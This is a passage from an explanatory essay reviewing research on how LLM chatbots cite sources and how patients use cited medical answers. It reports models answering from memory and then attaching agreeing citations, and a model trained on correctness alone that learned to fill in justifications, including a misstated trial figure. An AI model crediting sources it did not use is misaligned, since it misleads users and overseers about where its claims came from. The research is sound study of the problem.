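This is good evidence that the model attached links partly by matching words. It is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because the model could have read the fact in another passage and credited the wrong one. The 57% comes from a test designed to provoke the error, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

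*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) identifies the internal components that influence whether another model, Llama-3.1-8B, adds a citation. Manipulating those components could make the model add citations it had left out. An instruction to cite trusted sources might likewise lead a model to add an official link to a sentence it would have written anyway. I know of no experiment that has tested this.

### Changing the page and asking again

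In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether a model's answer depended on its passages. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original, it had used its memory.

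In one case, the altered passages said the Seljuk Empire began in 1866. The model gave the correct year, 1037, but cited two of the altered passages. In another, it followed the passages and dated the first iPhone to 1967.

The team tested six small open-weight models on 800 general-knowledge questions. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from the models' memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing from a citation about where the claim had come from.

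The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For a 14-billion-parameter model, memory accounted for 8.5% of claims when the false date was two to five years out, and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years out. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the lower figure is probably fairer. An earlier version of the test had left the true date visible in some passage titles, and fixing this cut one model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

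A model may also know a fact without using it to answer. One model could give the original number without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of them. So turning off search and getting the same answer shows only that the model could have answered from memory.

In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave a more useful answer, which included the passage's number, the number from its training, and a warning that the source looked wrong. Smaller models almost never did this. Such an answer would help a patient if a chatbot found the FDA's old ibuprofen label but had learned the 20-week threshold in training.

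Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims that a model had made from memory, using software that checks whether a passage supports a claim. The software did no better than chance. They had removed the true number from every passage, so each claim from memory contradicted the page it cited, and a competent checker should have detected that. The result shows that these particular checkers were poor at comparing numbers. Abbas and colleagues attribute it instead to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a page that agrees with its answer. That explanation is right for ordinary searches, but not for this experiment.

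### When memory and the document disagree

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models answer from memory or from a supplied document. It used 1,294 questions, including 249 on drug doses taken from UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. Six models answered each question from memory, then again with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one. The altered doses ranged from a tenth of the true figure to ten times as much.

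One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but 30 mg when given the reference document, which listed that dose. When the dose in the document was changed to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. When the dose was changed to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the document was right and memory was wrong, both followed the document about 90% of the time. These models are old, but the pattern matters for an instruction to use trusted sources, because the same tendency to follow documents that corrects an outdated memory can also replace a correct memory with a page's false claim.

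GPT-4 followed the supplied documents more often when the prompt said "Do not rely on your previous knowledge" than when it invited the model to use its judgement. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing "rely only on", and it suggests that the instruction does make answers depend more on the supplied text. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) points out that relying more on retrieved evidence can be the wrong behaviour when the evidence is false.

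Later work has tried to explain why models follow the document in some experiments and their own knowledge in others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a study in which models kept their own answer 47% of the time with another in which they followed the document 96% of the time. It attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, because the first study only swapped names in existing passages, while the second used fluent text. According to *Task Matters* (2025), the effect of a conflict also depends on whether the task calls for copying from the text, using the model's own knowledge, or combining the two. Newer models are still susceptible to conflicting text. *Three Regimes* cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that required its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly plausible text contradicted that knowledge.

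Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested an extreme case of this with medical evidence. They took 203 questions about treatments, each with reports of the relevant randomised trials, and replaced the real treatment with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly drew the conclusion that the altered trials supported. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped a little, but even then no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points when the treatment was false.

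The questions were about what "these studies" showed, so a model that reported the altered results was partly doing as asked, and its answer matched the documents it was given. An answer can be dangerous even when it depends entirely on a page from a trusted type of source, such as a randomised trial.

### Searching to confirm a guess

In those tests, researchers chose the documents. When a model runs its own search, its memory can influence the answer earlier, by affecting what it searches for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents use search to find answers or to check ones they already have.

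The researchers first removed the search tools and gave several recent models questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research problems. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. One model, MiniMax M2.5, solved 44.5% of the questions from memory.

They then gave six models a search tool that worked normally but covered a collection from which they had removed every document supporting the correct answer. On average, the models had solved 26.1% of questions without searching, but they solved 6.2% with this tool.

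The researchers also found that, for every model tested, more than half of the queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in the search results. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses. I think the evidence for this is mixed. Good human searchers also start from guesses, and a model searching only for confirmation might have kept its original answer when it found none. Misleading documents seem to have led the models to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. The score also gives no credit for abstaining, so a model that dropped an unsupported answer and said so would have scored the same as one that gave a wrong answer, even though it correctly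 followed the instruction to "rely only on trusted sources".

To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model solved fewer than 2% of them. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed similar effort on both sets. Models therefore seem to search much better when they already know roughly what they will find.

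The risk for a patient is that a model's outdated information leads it to an outdated page. A model that learned the old 30-week threshold in training might search for "FDA ibuprofen warning last 3 months of pregnancy" and find the old label. The label would appear to confirm the threshold, the link would be official, and the model might never retrieve the 2020 warning. An allowlist would not prevent this, since both pages are on the FDA's site.

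### Pages that a chatbot reads but doesn't credit

The third possible origin, an uncited page, is hard to study because companies reveal little about what their systems read. Some evidence comes from logs released by LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. The logs cover about 14,000 answers that 11 search systems from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google gave in March and April 2025.

All the systems could search the web, but 15.6% of the answers involved no recorded visit to a web page, and 30% cited nothing. Perplexity's models typically consulted ten relevant pages and left about five of them uncited. Google's Gemini models cited nothing in 92% of their answers.

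OpenAI's GPT-4o models seemed to cite nearly every page they read. But 7% of their citations led to pages that weren't in the logs, so either the logs were incomplete or the models had cited some pages from memory. If OpenAI logged mainly the pages that the answers cited, the models would seem to cite nearly everything they read even if they didn't.

An uncited page did not necessarily influence the answer. A model may open a blog that contains nothing useful and rightly not cite it. The logs also come from versions the companies offered to developers in 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. Still, the logs show that a model can cite far fewer pages than it opens.

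### Training a model to use its evidence

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) tried to train a medical model so that its answers would depend on the pages it cites. They first trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 38,000 examples of searching for medical evidence and answering with citations. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

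When the score counted only whether the final answer was correct, accuracy rose but the citations got worse. The model had learned to answer from memory and fill in a justification. In one example, it correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. It also stated, without a citation, that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial had found a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths, but only a 14% reduction in major events.

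Chen and colleagues therefore made credit for a correct answer conditional on the evidence:

score = correct × gate + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × relevance − 0.1 × searches used

"Correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A separate model rates how well the cited evidence supports each claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and "support" is the average rating. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and "support" is −0.5. "Relevance" is the share of searches that found relevant material, and "searches used" is the share of the eight-search limit that was used.

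Suppose the model answers correctly after three relevant searches, and its three claims score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The total is 1 + 0.425 + 0.2 − 0.0375, or about 1.59. If the last claim scores 0.20 instead, that one unsupported claim removes all credit for the correct answer, and the total is 0 − 0.25 + 0.2 − 0.0375, or about −0.09.

The researchers also tested dependence by replacing the evidence that the model had retrieved with evidence for unrelated questions.

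| Training | Correct answers | Claims uncited or unsupported | Correct answers with irrelevant evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 61.3% |
| Then rewarded mainly for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 69.4% |
| Then rewarded with the gate | 75.1% | 4.7% | 58.5% |

The model trained without the gate lost only five percentage points when its evidence became useless, so it had mostly been answering from memory. The gated model lost almost 17 points. It also scored 13.2 points higher for safety on a set of patient consultations.

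The swap shows that the model relies on the evidence as a whole, but not that each claim came from the page beside it. The training score measures whether the evidence supports a claim, so the model could still recall a claim, look for a page that agreed and get full credit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce only that the evidence supports a claim, not that the claim causally depends on it. The size of the drops is also uncertain. They report using a sample of 800 questions for the swap, yet the scores before the swap match those from the full question sets to two decimal places.

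When the search returned irrelevant evidence, the gated model's greater dependence on that evidence led it to answer fewer questions correctly than the model that relied on memory. That counts as a loss in a multiple-choice test. For a patient, it would be acceptable if the model said it had found nothing relevant, but an answer drawn from the wrong pages would be harmful.

### Does the origin matter if the page supports the claim?

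A patient could reasonably object that it doesn't matter whether the model read the cited page before writing its answer or found it afterwards. If the FDA's page says to avoid NSAIDs from 20 weeks of pregnancy, the advice is equally sound either way. Doctors often know the answer already and then look for a leaflet to hand over.

I think the objection is right when one current page settles the question and the patient reads it. The patient can then rely on the page, and a citation the chatbot added after writing its answer can help them find it as well as any other. But many people won't open the page, and they are trusting that the chatbot took its answer from there.

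The objection fails when guidance changes. An answer that depends on the FDA's page will change when the FDA revises the page, provided the search finds the new version. An answer from memory stays the same until the company trains a new model, and the search may still turn up an old page that supports it. A correct, well-cited answer today is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot will be right after the next revision. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o kept a wrong answer from memory only about 4% of the time when it had the right document, and about 9% when four other documents came with it. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers created the conflicts by altering documents and did not test real changes in medical advice, with old and new pages in the same results.

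Checking that the cited page supports the answer also fails when the evidence conflicts, because a model that starts with an answer and then looks for support can ignore every page that disagrees. If each of five pages has an independent 20% chance of supporting a particular false claim, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A link to that page would pass the check. On vaccines and autism, a model could cite the CDC for one answer or the AAP for the opposite one, and the cited page would fully support the answer either way. The reader needs to know that the sources disagree, and a citation chosen to match the answer hides this.

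An uncited page can have a similar influence even if every sentence in the answer is true. For example, a blog promoting short courses of ibuprofen could lead the model to stress the NHS's remark about three days and leave out the FDA's warning. Every link in the answer could still go to an official page that supports the sentence citing it.

The last exception is a claim that no permitted page covers. If the approved sites don't mention an herbal tea, the model might recall from old forum posts that the tea is safe in pregnancy and put that claim between two sentences with official links. Without a page to support the claim, the reader can judge it only by its origin. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should either cite itself as the source or leave out the citation. That would be honest about the tea, but a user who asked the chatbot to rely only on trusted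 sources had asked it to leave the claim out.

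## What patients do with answers that cite sources

Even if a chatbot's link works and the model took its claim from a page that supports it, the patient still has to decide what to do. The page describes patients in general, so its advice may not fit someone whose circumstances the chatbot doesn't know.

### The ibuprofen question with and without the week

A woman who is 24 weeks pregnant could ask about ibuprofen in several ways. The table gives an accurate answer to each.

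| What she asks | Accurate answer | What she might conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can I take ibuprofen for back pain? | Most adults can take it for a short time at the dose on the label. | She can take it. |
| Can I take ibuprofen while pregnant? | The NHS doesn't usually recommend it, especially after 20 weeks, but up to three days may be OK, depending on the stage and the reason. | Three days is fine. |
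| Can I take ibuprofen at 24 weeks of pregnancy? | The FDA advises avoiding it from 20 weeks unless a health professional considers it necessary. | She should ask before taking it. |

The first two answers could lead her to take a drug that the FDA advises her to avoid. Telling the chatbot to use trusted sources wouldn't prevent this, because trusted pages support all three answers. The chatbot would have to ask whether she is pregnant and how far along, or give the advice for each stage.

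Even in the third question, she may leave out something important, such as kidney disease, because she doesn't know that it matters.

The answer can also be incomplete. Suppose it correctly tells her to avoid ibuprofen from 20 weeks of pregnancy but doesn't mention that the FDA's warning also covers naproxen. She might then take naproxen instead.

### Ten medical cases and 1,298 members of the public

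Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people use a chatbot's medical knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten cases, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

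The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different model, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website, most often the NHS's. Participants chose a level of care for each case and named the medical conditions that informed their choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

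| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

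Bean and colleagues attribute the drop to failures of communication in both directions. They read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also change the models' advice. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

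Participants also struggled to use what the chatbots told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The Command R+ results are the most relevant to advice about sources, because that model searched the web before answering. It mentioned a relevant condition slightly more often than the other models did, but its users were no more likely to name one than users of the other models.

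All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing facts. The participants weren't ill, so they had less reason to be careful than real patients, but they had a written description of the case, which patients at home don't have. When Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. A chatbot that does well with simulated patients may therefore still fail with real ones.

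### Chatbots that ask before they advise

Doctors fill in missing facts by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases. A chatbot that answers the first message without asking questions skips this step.

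Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested a structured chatbot in Google's health app. In the study, 802 US adults prepared for a doctor's visit with either this chatbot, which followed a set workflow, or a plain one built on the same model. Conversations fitted the patient's health context 98.9% of the time with the structured chatbot and 90.4% with the plain one. Both figures are high, but preparing for a visit is easier than deciding whether to take a drug. Clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with patients' own, so a patient's satisfaction with an answer is a poor guide to how a doctor would judge it.

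Newer products can also misjudge a case when no information is missing. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on written cases. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases manageable at home. These rates may not apply to ordinary conversations, since *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests contributes to the failures.

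### How citations affect trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2025) tested whether people trust an answer more when it has citations. The researchers invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject, and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw answers with no citations, one citation or five.

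The valid citations were the top Google results for the finished answer, so they did not influence what ChatGPT wrote. The random ones were links from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and moving the mouse over it showed the web address.

People trusted answers with citations significantly more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The average rise was about 0.4 points, from 7.7 to 8.1, for valid and random citations combined. This is a rough estimate based on the paper's test statistic and the spread of the ratings. The statistical test treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

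It is less clear whether random, irrelevant citations raised trust. According to the abstract, they did, though people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. But the paper directly compares random citations with none only for answers whose citations participants had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

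Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, even though checking only required moving the mouse. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust when people checked, but participants chose when to check and may have checked the answers they already doubted.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that bad links can reassure people. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI Overviews answering nine questions, including how often adults need vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust in the text and willingness to share it, and invalid links raised both as much as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people with less education.

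Both experiments varied whether the links were valid, but not how official they looked. A link to the FDA may well reassure people more than a link to an unknown site. If so, asking for trusted sources would strengthen the effect.

### How many people check

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people recruited online, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of the 63 had cross-checked what the chatbot told them and 30 had followed its advice, so at least 18 had followed the advice without cross-checking it. Because the sample is small, the true rate of cross-checking among similar users could plausibly be from 11% to 30%. Chatbot users were less likely to cross-check what they read, and less likely to act on it, than users of search engines, health websites and social media.

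Larger surveys report more checking. Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026) describes a 2026 Harris poll of 1,285 people who used AI for medical information. In the poll, 37% said they checked the sources in the answer and 41% said they talked to a health professional. Merck Manuals, which publishes medical reference works and has its own AI search tool, paid for the poll. In April 2025, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed people about the AI summaries that appear above search results. Among those who search for health information online, 65% said they always or often went on to follow links to websites or other resources.

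By contrast, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

| Source | Who or what | Measure | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | People who search for health information online | Say they always or often follow links | 65% |
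| Merck Manuals | Users of AI for medical information | Say they check the answer's sources | 37% |
| Yun and Bickmore | Users of chatbots for health information | Say they cross-checked | 19% |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations, any topic | Participant moved the mouse over a citation | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Google pages with an AI summary, any topic | User clicked a link in the summary | 1% |

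The figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. Pew's figure covers searches on all topics, and many of the answers don't need checking. It also leaves out clicks on ordinary search results, which occurred in another 8% of visits, while Annenberg's question covered any website. People probably check more when their health is at stake, but they may also overestimate how often they checked.

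In a March 2026 poll, KFF (2026) found that 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other health professional. The figures for adults under 30 imply that more than half of the users in that group did not. Some of the people who didn't follow up will have had no need to, but nobody with medical training looked at how the answer applied to them. Gallup estimates from a survey in late 2025 that about 14 million US adults have skipped a medical visit after using AI.

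### Whether citations help people catch errors

A link lets readers catch mistakes, but it may also reassure people who never open it. Evidence supports both effects, though the studies measured different things.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured whether people reached the right answer after seeing a chatbot's. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who saw only its answer were right 21.8% of the time. Adding sources raised this to 31.8%. Participants also spent longer on the task when they had sources, especially when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that some were reading the sources.

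When the chatbot was wrong, more than two-thirds of participants' responses were also wrong, even when it cited sources. Sources helped less when the chatbot also explained its answer, raising the share of participants who were right from 17.2% to 23.1%. Chatbots usually explain their medical answers, so this condition is closer to what patients see.

Two other studies suggest that people judge a chatbot's claims better when they check its sources. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on data analysis in which citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate. In a pilot reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, people who opened a source accepted the chatbot's answer 58% of the time when the source matched it and 16% when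 it didn't. These figures are very uncertain because the pilot had only six participants.

The evidence for false reassurance comes mostly from trust ratings, and a slightly higher rating may not change what patients do. Suppose 100 patients get the same wrong answer with links, and 10 of them check the links, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment. At most those 10 can avoid the error because of the links. The links do more harm than good only if a larger number of the other 90 follow the answer because of them. None of these studies measured how many people follow wrong medical advice because it includes links.

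Links are worth asking for, mainly because a patient can't do much to check an answer without them. But they shouldn't make a patient trust the answer more if the patient won't open them. Patients may find it hard to disregard unopened links. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that about half of US adults say clear sourcing would make them more confident in health information from AI. In a May poll, KFF (2026) found that 69% of people who use AI for health information at least monthly are confident that they can tell whether it is true.

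### Checking one claim before acting on it

Checking every sentence of a long answer would take too long, but checking the one a patient plans to act on usually takes a few minutes. The steps below are meant to catch the errors that researchers have found in experiments on chatbots' answers, but the steps themselves don't come from a trial of patients.

1. Pick the sentence that would change the decision, and note its details, such as the drug, the dose, the length of treatment and the stage of pregnancy.
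2. Open the linked page and find the passage that supports the sentence. If searching for the drug's name finds nothing, try the name of its class, such as "NSAID". Compare the details, including words like "may" and "unless".
3. Read the page's warnings and exceptions, and look for any that apply to the patient.
4. Look for the date of the page or its last review.
5. Go directly to the website of a second organisation that doesn't answer to the same officials, and look for the same advice there.

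Suppose the chatbot tells the woman who is 24 weeks pregnant that the special warning about ibuprofen applies only in the last three months of pregnancy, and links to the FDA's old label. At the second step she finds no problem, because the page supports the claim. At the third she sees that the label also tells all pregnant women to ask a health professional first. At the fourth she finds no date, which is a reason for caution. The fifth could lead her to the British regulator's page, which advises avoiding the drug from 20 weeks.

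If the cited pages disagree, or a patient can't find the passage that supports the answer, she should ask a pharmacist, midwife or doctor before taking the drug. She can also ask the chatbot which facts about her could change its answer, since she may not know, for example, that her kidney disease matters. The chatbot's list may be incomplete, but she can show it to the pharmacist too. Anyone with symptoms that could be an emergency should get medical help without checking the answer first.
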